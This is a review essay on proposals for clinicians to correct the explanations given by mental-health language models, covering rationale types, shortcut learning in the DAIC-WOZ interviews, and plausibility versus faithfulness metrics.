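# Clinicians correcting the explanations of mental-health language models: the proposals, the evidence and the practical limits

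## What these models do, and what it means to correct an explanation

Language models can estimate from a piece of writing whether its author shows signs of suicide risk or of depression, psychosis or another mental disorder. A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from very large amounts of text. Developers adapt it to a clinical task by training it further on labelled examples or by describing the task in a written instruction, called a prompt. Many of these systems now give a reason with their estimate. Explanation correction means that a clinician changes the stated reason where it is clinically unsound, usually in the hope that the model will come to rely on better evidence.

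### From text to label

The text may be a social-media post, an interview transcript or a note from a patient's record. The simplest output is a single label. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts transcripts of a clinical interview into two classes, high risk of psychosis and healthy. The software divides each transcript into the interview's 15 symptom domains, a language model writes a short third-person summary of each part, and a classifier labels each summary. The most common label becomes the transcript's label. Accuracy passed 90%, but labeling every transcript high-risk would have been about 84% accurate, because that was the share of high-risk transcripts in the data.

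Other systems produce a score. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, used language models to estimate each participant's PHQ-8 total from 189 interviews. The PHQ-8 is a questionnaire about eight symptoms of depression, and a total of 10 or more counts as a positive screen.

A symptom list is a more detailed form of explanation. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes a prompt that covers nine symptoms of depression one at a time. The model must label each symptom "present", "absent" or "unclear". If it answers "present" or "absent", it must also copy a short span from the post as evidence.

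The running example is an invented post: "I can't sleep, nothing feels worth doing, my therapist changed my meds." Under that prompt, a good answer would mark two symptoms as present: sleep trouble, citing "I can't sleep", and anhedonia (loss of interest or pleasure), citing "nothing feels worth doing". It would mark the other seven symptoms as unclear. A cruder classifier would return only the word "depressed".

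To train or test these systems, researchers need texts that have already been labelled, and the labels come from very different sources. Puspo, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media*, reviewed 45 datasets of interviews, clinical notes, essays and similar texts, 33 of which concern depression. Some datasets take their labels from diagnoses that clinicians made under the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, or coded under the ICD, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Others use a scale that a clinician fills in after an interview, or a questionnaire that the patient fills in. In others, annotators label the texts after reading them, or the writers have declared a condition themselves. Puspo and colleagues treat the clinician's instruments as the most reliable, but clinicians have little time to use them. Questionnaires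 are easier to use at scale, but people misremember and distort their answers, and annotators without professional guidance are less accurate. A few of the datasets come with no account of how they were labelled.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (*Large Language Models in Mental Health*, 2026) found a similar spread in research on social media. Researchers in that area sometimes also expand a small set of expert-checked labels into a larger one, or use a language model to assign the labels.

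So "depressed" can mean a clinician's diagnosis, a total on a form or a remark that somebody made about themselves. A label on a single sentence means less than any of these. In *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition* (2026), it means only that the sentence matches a symptom; the annotators did not have to establish how long the symptom had lasted, how severe it was or whether another condition explained it. Labels also depend on the instrument used. *ReDSM5* (Bao, Pérez and Parapar, 2025) started from 1,484 Reddit posts that experts had already annotated using the Beck Depression Inventory, another self-report questionnaire. A licensed psychologist re-annotated the posts for the nine DSM-5 symptoms of depression and found none in 392 of them.

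The output also depends on which model is used. Lin combined 11 open models (which anyone can download) with different prompts and scoring rules, producing 880 automated raters for the same interviews. Differences between models accounted for 30.0% of the variance in the summed symptom scores, compared with 10.5% for stable differences between participants. Two of the models, in their typical set-ups, ranked participants almost equally well, yet one would flag 24 people in 100 and the other 80. An explanation therefore applies to one model's output, and a clinician who corrects it may be correcting the reason for an answer that another model of similar quality would not have given.

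### Highlights, scores and sentences

A rationale is the passage of text, or the short written statement, that a person or a model gives as the reason for a label. The simplest kind is a highlighted passage. In *Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2023) trained models to decide whether a Reddit post showed a depressive symptom and to quote the words that showed it. In one design, a single model writes the label and then the quotation. In another, one model classifies the post and a second model, which had no part in the decision, supplies the quotation. A clinician could not tell from the output which design produced it. The researchers preferred quotations to free prose partly because they could measure the overlap with passages that annotators had marked, and partly because a model restricted to quoting is less able to make things up.

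An attribution is a score for each input word that estimates how much the word contributed to the output. One common way to compute it is LIME, which Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, use in their work on text and image classification in general. LIME needs no access to the model's internals. For a text, the procedure makes many variants with some of the words missing, runs the model on each variant, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. It chooses word weights *w* and a constant *b* so as to minimise

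Σ k(x, x′) · [f(x′) − (w · ψ(x′) + b)]²

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the original text and *x′* is a variant of it. ψ(x′) is a row of ones and zeros that records which words the variant still contains, and k(x, x′) gives more influence to variants close to the original. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short. A word's weight is positive if the word pushed the output towards the predicted label and negative if it pushed the output away. For the invented post, suppose the weights are 0.41 for "therapist", 0.33 for "meds" and less than 0.05 for every other word.

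Fong and colleagues use a related method, SHAP, which scores a word by its average influence on the prediction. Their classifier takes machine-written summaries as input, so the scores apply to the words of the summary and only indirectly to what the patient said.

A free-text explanation gives the reason in sentences. For the invented post, it might be "The writer reports insomnia and a loss of interest in activities." Sentences can name a symptom that no single word expresses, but they can also assert things that the post does not support. Models have human examples to imitate, because the psychologist who annotated *ReDSM5* wrote a brief clinical rationale for each decision.

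Some systems produce reasons for labels that they did not assign. *Psychological Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a shared task, a competition in which every entrant uses the same data. The organisers supplied Reddit posts together with a suicide-risk level, and the entrants' systems had to justify that level by highlighting parts of the posts and by writing a summary. Such a justification may be useful to a reader, but it cannot explain how the model chose the level, because the model did not choose it. Researchers call an explanation plausible when a person would accept the reason and faithful when it describes what the model relied on, so a well-chosen quotation can be plausible without being faithful.

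### Four kinds of expert feedback

The phrase "expert in the loop" covers several activities that have little in common beyond the presence of an expert. The invented post shows how far apart they are:

| Feedback | What the clinician might supply |
|---|---|
| Correcting the label | "Not depressed" in place of "depressed" |
| Correcting the explanation | The label stands; "I can't sleep" and "nothing feels worth doing" replace "therapist" and "meds" |
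| Rating the explanation | 2 points out of 5 for the relevance of "therapist" and "meds" |
| Helping with the design | A request for whole phrases, grouped by symptom, in place of single words |

Label correction is the oldest and most familiar of these. In active learning, for example, software selects the unlabelled texts likely to improve the model most, and an annotator labels them, sometimes without seeing any reason for the model's guess. Even when people do see a reason, they may not be able to change it. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveyed 15 studies, mostly of general text classification, in which people inspect explanations and give feedback that developers then use to update the model. In three of the 15, the feedback consisted only of labels.

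In explanation correction, the clinician replaces or amends the reason the model gives. With highlights, the clinician removes some passages and marks others. With attributions, the clinician points out words whose scores are too high or too low, and with free text the clinician edits the sentences. These edits may change only the words on the screen. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni excluded work that improves explanations but leaves the model unchanged.

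Ratings are much more common than corrections in the mental-health literature, and the two are easily confused. For their 2023 study of Reddit posts, Bao and colleagues asked two psychologists and a speech therapist to mark 209 machine-produced explanations in a spreadsheet as relevant (1) or not relevant (0). The three assessors judged 73%, 53% and 77% of the explanations relevant. The spreadsheet had no column for a better passage, so an assessor who saw that a model had quoted the wrong sentence could reject the quotation but not replace it. In *DepressionAgent* (2026), clinicians rated the evidence and reasoning that a system produced from speech, video and text. Of the ratings for relevance of evidence, 81.3% were at or above the midpoint of the scale. The paper presents the ratings as a test of plausibility and does not claim to have established clinical validity.

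Design feedback is about how explanations are presented. Fong and colleagues developed new formats in consultation with clinicians, then asked 28 experts, including psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and research assistants, to rate how interpretable each format was on a five-point scale. Plots of single words scored 2.18 on average, while a chart of symptom domains with a short narrative beside it scored 4.32. These ratings are good evidence of what clinicians like to read. They do not indicate whether the classifier used sound evidence, because every format was based on the same classifier and a separate language model wrote the narratives.

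### Right for the wrong reasons

In Teso and Kersting's procedure, CAIPI, the software selects a text, predicts its label, computes an explanation and shows all three to a person. It then retrains the model with the person's response and repeats the cycle. Teso and Kersting distinguish three cases to determine when an explanation needs correcting.

- *Right for the right reasons.* The label and the explanation are both correct, and the person does nothing. For the invented post, the output is "depressed" and the high scores fall on "can't sleep" and "nothing feels worth doing".
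- *Wrong for the wrong reasons.* The label is wrong, and the person supplies the right one. Teso and Kersting regard the explanation as necessarily wrong too, but they do not ask the person to act on it.
- *Right for the wrong reasons.* The label is correct and the explanation is not. Only here does the person correct the explanation.

The running example belongs to the third case. Suppose the writer does meet the dataset's standard for "depressed". The model outputs "depressed", and the high scores fall on "therapist" and "meds". A clinician who checked only the label would mark this post correct, and it would count as correct in any accuracy figure, so someone has to look at the explanation to find the fault.

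In Teso and Kersting's version, the correction is the set of words that have a non-zero weight in the explanation but that the person believes are irrelevant. For the invented post, those words would be "therapist" and "meds". The clinician in the running example also marks the two clauses that should have counted. This gives a training method more information, but the clinician must search the post for evidence as well as strike out what is wrong.

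The second case fits clinical text less well than the other two. A new parent might write "I can't sleep", and a model might highlight those words and output "depressed". A clinician could accept that sleep trouble is a symptom of depression and still reject the conclusion. Teso and Kersting's scheme would collect the corrected label but not the clinician's view that the evidence was reasonable.

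A model can learn to give weight to the word "therapist" because of how its training data was labelled. The word can act as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for a reason unrelated to the condition. People who already have a diagnosis are likely to write about therapists and medication. If researchers gathered their "depressed" posts from users who had disclosed a diagnosis, those words would predict the label whether or not the writer was currently depressed. The model could then do well on similar posts but miss a person with identical symptoms who has never seen a therapist, presumably the kind of person a screening tool is meant to find.

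Lin measured something comparable in interviews by giving models only the interviewer's half of the conversation. The models still ranked participants a little better than chance, with a median AUC of 0.59. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen participant with a positive screen ranks above one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Interviewers' follow-up questions depend on what people have told them, so the questions alone carry some information about the answers. This small effect does not prove that a model given the whole transcript relies on the questions.

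A second clinician might disagree with the correction in the running example. A change of medication can disturb sleep, so they might want "meds" to stay marked as a possible cause of the insomnia, even if not as a sign of depression.

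## What has been proposed, and the argument behind it

Five papers published between 2022 and 2026 propose that feedback from clinicians should shape mental-health models. The proposed tasks range from labelling extra examples to editing a model's evidence criterion by criterion. Only two papers report a test, and neither shows that correcting a model's reasons changes what the model relies on.

### What the proposals ask of clinicians

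Chandler, Foltz and Elvevåg (2022), in *Improving the Applicability of AI for Psychiatric Applications through Human-in-the-loop Methodologies*, propose involving experts in psychiatry at every stage of building and using a model. They tested one form of this on software that scores how well a person retells a story. They chose the training examples by active learning instead of the usual random selection, and the model needed less than half as much training data to reach a given accuracy. Active learning also showed them where the model was least confident.

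That saves real time when an expert has to label every example. But the human input was only a label for each example, with no comment on the model's reasons. Chandler and colleagues suggest that the approach may also protect against spurious predictions, which is doubtful where the model has learned a shortcut. A classifier that had learned that "therapist" means "depressed" would be confident about the invented post, so a procedure that selects low-confidence examples would skip it. If a clinician did see the post, they would confirm the label, and the next round of training would strengthen the link between "therapist" and "depressed". Active learning would help only if it happened to select posts where the shortcut fails, such as one by a recovered patient who still sees a therapist.

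The proposal closest to explanation correction is *Self-Evolving Human-Centered Framework for Explainable Depression Symptom Annotation* by Cao, Pham and colleagues (2026). They aim to build better datasets and say explicitly that the system is not for diagnosing patients. A language model first picks out passages that might be evidence, then works through the criteria for major depressive disorder in DSM-5-TR, the American diagnostic manual, and finally combines its findings into a diagnostic label and a severity rating. An expert verifies the result. The system exports the evidence, reasoning and edit history along with the labels, so later users of the dataset can trace how each label was reached.

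The system stores the expert's feedback in an Example Memory and a Reflection Memory, which it is meant to use to improve later annotations without retraining. For the invented post, an expert might delete "my therapist changed my meds" from the evidence, and the system could then use that edit when another post mentions a therapist. Because the language model itself would not change, the edit could affect only the input the system gives it next time, and emptying the memory would presumably end that effect.

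In a pilot study on expert-reviewed samples, Cao and colleagues report more consistent annotations, better explanations and less manual revision. They leave to future work an evaluation over multiple feedback cycles, which would show whether the stored edits improve later drafts. The reduction in revision is also hard to interpret by itself, because experts revise less when drafts are better, but also when they have become more willing to accept drafts unchanged.

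Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025), in *From Explainability to Action*, are more concerned with the form of the explanation. They argue that giving a psychiatrist a SHAP plot in a 15-minute consultation only adds more data to interpret. Under their design, a second language model takes the SHAP or LIME scores, looks up clinical guidelines and the patient's history, and writes a short narrative. The narrative should include the system's finding, the evidence and reasoning behind it, and the system's level of confidence. The experts who rated formats for CHiRPE also preferred a narrative to plots of single words. Kandala and colleagues recommend continuous feedback loops with clinicians and patients, but they don't specify what a clinician would correct or what the correction would change.

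That gap matters more in their design than in a simpler one. Suppose the narrative for the invented post cites the change of medication as a sign of depression. The classifier may have relied on "meds", SHAP may have overestimated the word's influence, or the second language model may have added the claim. A clinician who strikes out the sentence cannot tell which of these went wrong, and each needs a different fix. Kandala and colleagues acknowledge that a generated explanation may misrepresent the model's reasoning and call for automated audits of faithfulness, but they report no experiment.

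Kandala and Moharir, two of the same authors, describe the correction step more directly in a later three-page paper, *How Human-AI Collaboration Illuminates Mental Health Care* (2026). They envisage clinicians who question the explanations, override the recommendations and send corrections back to refine the system. They also outline a validation study in which clinicians would judge how comprehensible and clinically relevant the explanations are, and patients would report their trust and how much empathy they perceived. The researchers would measure whether trust is well calibrated and whether the system's output agrees with clinical decisions. The outline includes a channel for corrections, but none of these measures would show whether a correction had changed what the model relies on. A system could score well on all of them because its explanations were well written.

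Chen, Schultebraucks and Wu (2026), in *A cautionary tale for AI and machine learning in psychiatry*, make the broadest case, for what they call "human-assisted AI". They note that models get worse over time because patient data, users' behaviour and clinical practice change. Clinicians would counter this by giving incremental feedback, contributing prior knowledge and introducing relevant new data. The article is a perspective piece with no experiment. In support, it cites the active-learning study by Chandler and colleagues and a 2019 paper by Teso and Kersting on correcting explanations. But people supply different things in the two methods, so a result about needing fewer labels doesn't show whether correcting a model's reasons works.

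Chen, Schultebraucks and Wu have good evidence that psychiatric models can fail on new data. They cite research in which models that had predicted treatment outcomes in schizophrenia did no better than chance when applied to independent clinical trials. They also cite research suggesting that incorrect AI recommendations may mislead clinicians, which is a problem for a plan that relies on clinicians to catch the errors.

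### The argument in five premises

None of these papers sets out the full argument for correcting explanations. The version reconstructed here from their claims and unstated assumptions needs five premises. The invented post, with its high scores on "therapist" and "meds", illustrates each one.

1. Models sometimes rely on features that a clinician would reject. The classifier really does call the writer depressed because of "therapist" and "meds".
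2. The explanation reveals those features. The high scores on the two words reflect what the classifier used, so a clinician who reads them learns where the problem lies.
3. A correction changes what the model relies on. After the clinician strikes out the two words and marks "I can't sleep" and "nothing feels worth doing", the classifier gives less weight to the first pair and more to the second, in this post and in others like it.
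4. A model that relies on clinician-approved features does better on new data. The corrected classifier finds more of the depressed people who have never seen a therapist, or makes fewer mistakes at another clinic.
5. Clinicians agree enough, and have time enough, to supply usable corrections. Most of them would strike out the same words, and a service could spare them to do it for as many posts as the training method needs.

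The argument fails if any one of these assumptions is false. If the explanation lists words that the classifier did not use, the clinician is correcting something that had no effect on the classification. If the correction changes only the displayed explanation, the clinician sees a better reason for an output that the same faulty process produced, which is arguably worse than seeing the bad reason.

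Even when a correction changes the model, performance may not improve. A classifier that has stopped using "therapist" might start using "appointment" or "insurance", which predict the same label for much the same reason and which nobody has yet rejected. The rejected words may also be informative. People who take medication for depression are more likely to be depressed than people picked at random, so a model that ignores medication could do worse even on new data, although a clinician would endorse its explanations.

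Some of the proposals could succeed even if part of the argument is wrong. In Cao and colleagues' work, experts correct evidence that goes into a dataset, which could be useful even if the corrections never improved the annotating model. The dataset would still depend on experts who agree with one another and have the time. Chandler and colleagues found a saving in training data that doesn't depend on explanations.

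### Ellie's questions

The first premise has direct support from DAIC-WOZ, a set of recorded interviews that many researchers have used to train depression classifiers. The interviewer is an animated character named Ellie. A human operator controls Ellie by choosing from 191 fixed prompts, which include questions, expressions of sympathy and murmurs such as "uh huh". Some developers let their models read Ellie's prompts as well as the participant's answers, reasoning that a question gives context to its answer. These models tended to score higher than models that read only the answers.

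Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that Ellie's prompts revealed the label. They trained two kinds of classifier, a Longformer (a language model built for long documents) and a graph network, which links each interview to the words it contains and those words to one another. One version of each used only the participant's answers, and the other used only Ellie's prompts. The training set had 107 interviews, 30 of them with depressed participants, and the evaluation set had 35, including 12 with depressed participants.

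| What the classifier read | Longformer: F1 (errors in 35) | Graph network: F1 (errors in 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's answers only | 0.72 (9) | 0.85 (5) |
| Ellie's prompts only | 0.84 (5) | 0.88 (4) |
| Both, with "depressed" only if the two versions agree | 0.79 (6) | 0.90 (3) |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and takes both missed cases and false alarms into account. The figures here are averages of the F1 scores for the depressed and control groups. The paper gives only the F1 scores, so the error counts are inferred from them. They are the only whole numbers that produce those scores with 12 depressed and 23 control participants.

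A classifier that never saw a word from the participant did at least as well as one that saw every word. The size of the advantage is much less certain. For the graph network, the difference is a single interview. Burdisso and colleagues also chose each model's training settings through a 100-trial search for the highest F1 and reported the scores from that search, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic for every version. The 0.90 in the bottom row was the highest result yet reported on this dataset from text alone. Burdisso and colleagues got it by exploiting the flaw on purpose, and they present it as a measure of how much a system can gain from the flaw.

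To locate the problem, they used a convenient property of the graph network. It gives every word, as well as every interview, a probability of belonging to the depressed group. They counted a word *w* as a keyword if

P(depressed | w) > 0.5

and then plotted where the keywords fell in each interview, from the first line to the last. In the version that read participants' answers, the keywords turned up all over the interviews, with no clear pattern. In the version that read Ellie's prompts, they clustered in a few places, above all in one stretch after the midpoint. Almost every interview with a depressed participant had keywords there, and the control interviews looked clearly different. The stretch was mostly the part of the interview where Ellie asks about past mental-health problems. In one interview the classifier had used just four questions from that part and had disregarded everything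 else Ellie said.

This happens because of how the operator runs the interview. Ellie may ask any participant whether they have been diagnosed with depression. If they say yes, Ellie asks follow-up questions, such as how long ago they were diagnosed and whether they still go to therapy. These questions reveal the participant's answer, so a classifier can detect it without reading anything the participant said.

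A further test on the Longformer supported the same conclusion. When Burdisso and colleagues trained it on only the second half of Ellie's prompts, it scored 0.84, the same as with the whole interview. With only the first half, the score fell to 0.60. The scores for the two halves of the participants' answers were much closer, at 0.67 and 0.73.

These results are much stronger than Lin's, whose language models ranked participants only slightly better than chance from the interviewer's half of the conversation, though the two studies use different measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable. The gap is probably because Lin's models followed written instructions, while the classifiers here could learn from 107 labelled interviews which questions went with which label. If so, the shortcut comes mainly from training on the labels, and a model that has only been prompted may be less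 prone to it.

The first premise is therefore true of at least some models, but it is unclear how common the problem is. Burdisso and colleagues limit their claim to the text of this one collection and warn that the finding may not apply to social-media posts, where there is no interviewer to provide clues.

The study also gives some support to the second premise, because looking at keywords did reveal what the classifier was using. But the conditions were unusually favourable: the researchers already had a suspicion to test, the word probabilities were part of the model, and they saw the pattern in a plot of all the interviews together. A clinician reviewing the explanations one interview at a time would have seen highlighted questions about diagnosis and therapy, and might well have approved them because those are ordinary topics in an assessment of depression.

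Some evidence suggests that clinicians consider this information relevant. *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) describes reference explanations that annotators wrote for interviews with Ellie, following guidelines that the researchers had discussed with a licensed psychiatrist. The annotators first had to establish whether the participant had a history of depression. If the participant reported a diagnosis, the explanation opened with that fact. The annotators agreed more closely on history than on symptoms, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.91 for history and 0.82 for symptoms.

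A past diagnosis can be useful background but poor evidence that somebody is depressed now. In the interview where the classifier used four questions, the participant was diagnosed at about age ten and had not been in therapy since their teens. A clinician would probably want to keep the diagnosis in the explanation without letting it decide the label. A clinician who can only mark the word "diagnosed" as relevant or irrelevant can't express that.

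### Changing the data instead

In the DAIC-WOZ study, Burdisso and colleagues found the shortcut but did not correct any explanations. They advised caution about training models on the interviewer's prompts, and the obvious way to follow that advice is to leave the prompts out. In this case, that looks like a better remedy than correcting explanations. A developer can delete the prompts from every interview at once, whereas a clinician would have to strike out the same few questions in interview after interview and then depend on the training method to generalise from the corrections.

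Deleting the prompts has drawbacks too. The Longformer made nine errors on the participants' answers and five on Ellie's prompts, so a developer who deletes the prompts may have to report a worse score on this dataset, even if the model is sounder. The answers can also still reveal the diagnosis. The participant in the four-question interview later mentioned a therapist, a psychologist and a psychiatrist, and a model that reads only the answers could learn to use those words. The scattered keywords suggest that the graph network did not rely heavily on any one part of the answers, but another model might.

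Chen, Schultebraucks and Wu describe another remedy, which is to build the restriction into the training. They propose it for biomarkers, measurable signs of a condition such as a pattern of brain activity, and for simple linear models. The procedure chooses a list of feature weights **w** that minimises

‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖, subject to ZXw = 0

The table X holds one row of features per person, y holds the outcomes, and Xw gives the model's predictions. λ sets how strongly large weights in w are discouraged. Z holds the confounders, which are variables that could create a misleading link between the features and the outcome. The condition ZXw = 0 forces the predictions to be uncorrelated with every confounder. No clinician has to review individual cases, but someone has to know what the confounders are and have recorded them for each person.

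Applied to the interviews, this constraint would suppress much of the real difference between the participants along with the shortcut. Suppose Z indicates whether Ellie asked the follow-up questions about a diagnosis. In this dataset, those questions are so closely tied to the depressed group that predictions uncorrelated with them could hardly separate the two groups. Deleting the prompts removes less information, because the model can still use whatever the participants say about their sleep, mood or interests.

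Both remedies work best when the unwanted feature is easy to isolate, as Ellie's lines are. The invented post has no interviewer's lines to delete. A developer could remove the word "therapist" from every post, but that would also remove it from posts such as "my therapist is worried I'll hurt myself", where a clinician would want the model to use it. A correction that applies to a phrase in its context could, in principle, treat the two posts differently.

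## Why a convincing explanation may not be a true one

The second premise is that an explanation reveals which features the model used. Burdisso and colleagues could check whether their model used Ellie's questions because the word probabilities they plotted were part of the model. A clinician who reads a highlighted post or a short paragraph can judge whether the stated reason makes clinical sense, but can't see whether the model used it.

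### Plausible and faithful

The first property is called plausibility and the second faithfulness. In *PIFU*, Priyadarshana, Senanayake and Liang propose a framework for evaluating machine-written explanations of depression and anxiety labels. They argue that faithfulness should be measured without human judgement.

Suppose two classifiers both label the invented post "depressed", and both display "I can't sleep" and "nothing feels worth doing" as the reason. Classifier A relies on those clauses, but classifier B relies on "therapist" and "meds". A second model, trained on passages that clinicians have marked, chooses what B displays. The clinician sees the same post, label and highlights from both classifiers, so even a very skilled clinician would have no basis for rating the two explanations differently.

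Now suppose that classifier B displays "therapist" and "meds". The explanation is faithful, but a clinician would rate it badly. The low rating fairly reflects a fault in the classifier, and a developer who tried to raise the rating by changing only the display would hide that fault.

The two properties combine in four ways, with different consequences for explanation correction:

| | The model relied on the stated reason | The model relied on something else |
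|---|---|---|
| **The reason looks sound** | The clinician rightly leaves it alone | The clinician approves it, and any fault stays hidden |
| **The reason looks unsound** | The clinician finds a real fault | The clinician corrects a fault the model may not have |

The top-right case is probably the most harmful, because nothing prompts the clinician to look further.

### What happens when the evidence is removed

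One way to find out what a model relied on is to change the text and see whether the output changes. Two common measures do this with a rationale. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label when it reads the full text *x*. Let f(r) be the probability when it reads only the rationale *r*, and f(x∖r) the probability when it reads everything except the rationale. Then

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r)

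comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖r)

A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means the rationale alone nearly reproduces the prediction. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means removing the rationale weakens the prediction.

Suppose the rationale for the invented post is its two symptom clauses, and the classifier gives "depressed" a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.85 on the rationale alone and 0.80 when the rationale is removed. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, which looks good. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, which looks poor because the classifier still gives "depressed" a high probability when only "my therapist changed my meds" remains.

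The classifier may have relied mostly on the words about treatment, in which case the symptom clauses are a poor account of its decision. Or either symptoms or signs of treatment may be enough for the classifier, in which case the symptom clauses do matter, but deleting them has little effect because the other evidence remains. The 0.85 gives some support to the second possibility, since the classifier reached it without any words about treatment. But it doesn't show which evidence the classifier relied on when both were present.

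On either reading, a clinician could object that the classifier treats a mention of therapy and medication as nearly enough for a label of depression. On the second reading, the displayed rationale is accurate but incomplete, so a clinician who saw only the two symptom clauses would not learn what else the classifier relied on.

The scores also have to be compared with a baseline, such as the score for an empty post. A classifier trained mostly on positive examples might give an empty post a 0.75 probability of "depressed". The words about treatment, which scored 0.80, would then have added only 0.05, and even the symptom clauses only 0.10.

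Deleting words can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, which is a well-known weakness of these tests. In this example the rationale consists of whole clauses, so the remaining text reads normally. If the rationale were just "can't" and "nothing", the remaining text would begin "I sleep, feels worth doing", which is ungrammatical and reverses the meaning. A fall in the probability could then reflect the odd grammar or the new meaning as much as the loss of evidence. LIME has the same problem because it also deletes words. Developers can replace words instead of deleting them, or include fragments in the model's training, though that training can itself change both scores.

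*DepressionAgent*, whose system assesses video blogs, comes closest to a deletion test among the mental-health studies here. When the researchers removed explicit depression-related words from the transcripts, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.2%. When they removed every sentence containing such a word, it fell to 86.9%. Nearly all the decline was in recall, the share of depression videos that the system found, which dropped from 93.7% to 82.7%. So the system used the explicit language, but it could usually reach the right label without it.

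That is evidence of redundancy, but it does not test the system's stated reasons. The researchers removed the same kind of vocabulary from every transcript, whatever evidence the system had cited for that video. They also left the sound unchanged, so the deleted words were still audible. This probably made little difference, as the system labelled only 57.1% of videos correctly from sound alone. A direct test would remove the passages the system cited in each case and compare the effect with that of removing other passages of similar length.

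### Agreement with experts, under several names

Researchers more often compare an explanation with the passages an expert marked in the same text. This measures plausibility, although the published names for it often suggest that it measures something else.

In *WellDunn*, Mohammadi, Raff and colleagues (2024) used 3,092 Reddit posts in which experts had highlighted the evidence for one of four affected areas of wellness, such as physical or social. To see what each model focused on, they took the four tokens (words or pieces of words) with the highest attention. Attention is a set of internal weights that control how much the model draws on each token as it processes the others. They then counted the posts in which those four tokens overlapped by at least 50% with the passage the expert had highlighted.

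For seven small models, the share of such posts ranged from 0.00 to 0.28, depending on the model and the training objective. RoBERTa, with the ordinary objective, scored 0.00 even though it classified the posts about as well as any of the others. Two larger models, LLaMA and MedAlpaca, also scored 0. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that the models may classify posts correctly for the wrong reasons, and recommend exploring explicit feedback from experts to address this.

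The overlap scores only weakly support that diagnosis. Researchers disagree about whether attention explains a model's output at all. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and reply that their dataset, unlike those in earlier studies, has expert explanations to check attention against. But that check can only show whether attention looks plausible. If attention is a poor guide to what the model used, a mismatch with the expert's explanation is little evidence of why the model gave its output.

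The score is also hard to interpret, because the 50% could refer to the four tokens or to the expert's passage. The posts average 112 words and the passages about 25. If at least two of the four tokens must fall inside the passage, four words picked at random would succeed in roughly a fifth of posts. Most of the models would then be near chance or below it, and RoBERTa's attention would fall on the experts' words less often than chance, perhaps because it concentrates on punctuation. If the tokens must cover half of the passage, low scores were inevitable, because four tokens could almost never cover that much.

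When the researchers changed the training objective for a model called XLNet, its overlap score rose from 0.03 to 0.23, but its classification score rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. XLNet may have come to rely on better evidence without classifying much better, or its attention may have shifted while the basis for its classifications stayed much the same. The overlap score can't show which happened.

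Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task*, describe the competition in which systems had to justify a suicide-risk level that the organisers supplied. Two graduate students in clinical psychology marked the supporting evidence in 162 posts by 125 Reddit users. The main score was recall:

Recall = (1/|E|) Σₑ maxₕ R(e, h)

Here *e* is a passage in the set *E* that the annotators marked, and *h* is a passage that the system highlighted. R is BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, so near matches also count. For each marked passage, the formula takes its highest BERTScore against any highlighted passage, then averages these scores. The best entries from the 15 teams scored between 0.577 and 0.944, and all but one scored at least 0.850.

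The winning entry used one classifier to find sentences that suggested suicide risk. If that produced too little text, it added the sentences that a second classifier had judged most negative in tone, and sometimes passages chosen by a language model. Annotators would often mark very negative sentences, so this is a sensible way to score well. But none of these models had assigned the risk level. The entry also gained from highlighting a lot of text. When the organisers reduced the scores of systems that highlighted more than the annotators had, its score fell from 0.944 to 0.489.

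Another team came closer to explaining an actual decision by training its own suicide-risk classifier and using SHAP to find the phrases that had contributed to the classifier's output. Those phrases had a recall of 0.850 against the annotators' passages, the second lowest. One entry is weak evidence, and the SHAP phrases may have matched the passages poorly for other reasons, but the result fits the idea that a more faithful method can look less plausible. Chim and colleagues say that the task cannot support claims that the extracted evidence explains a person's risk.

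Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025) use the terms less carefully in *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*. Mental-health professionals highlighted passages showing signs of depression in 1,017 social-media posts and assigned the passages to 12 symptoms. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, then explained whether each post showed depression. The researchers measured the share of the experts' passages that appeared in each explanation and called this share "faithfulness". The averages ranged from 0.454 to 0.618.

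A model could score 1.0 on this measure by copying out the entire post, regardless of how it reached its answer. Length seems to have affected the scores. GPT-4.1 scored 0.618 without worked examples in its prompt and 0.578 with them, and Bolegave and Bhattacharya suggest the explanations written without examples covered more because they were often longer.

The same study shows that incomplete explanations can still get high scores from an automatic judge. GPT-4.1 also rated every explanation, including its own, for clarity and for whether it tied phrases correctly to symptoms. The average scores were between 4.93 and 4.99 out of 5, even though the explanations had missed between 38% and 55% of the experts' passages.

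Fong and colleagues use "faithfulness" in yet another sense. Using an automatic check, they found that 6.76% of statements in the narratives written for CHiRPE contradicted the material they summarised. This is a useful test of accuracy, but a narrative can describe the interview correctly and still misrepresent the classifier.

In PIFU, faithfulness does at least concern the model. Priyadarshana and colleagues start from the idea that an explanation is unfaithful if it would lead to a different prediction from the one the model made. What matters is whether the explanation predicts the model's decision, even when that decision is wrong. To put this into practice, they propose scoring the importance of every input feature twice, once with the explanation added to the input and once without it. They then calculate the distance between the two sets of scores:

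D = √( Σᵢ (φᵢ(with) − φᵢ(without))² )

φᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. The explanation counts as faithful if D is no larger than a threshold, which the researchers would set by experiment.

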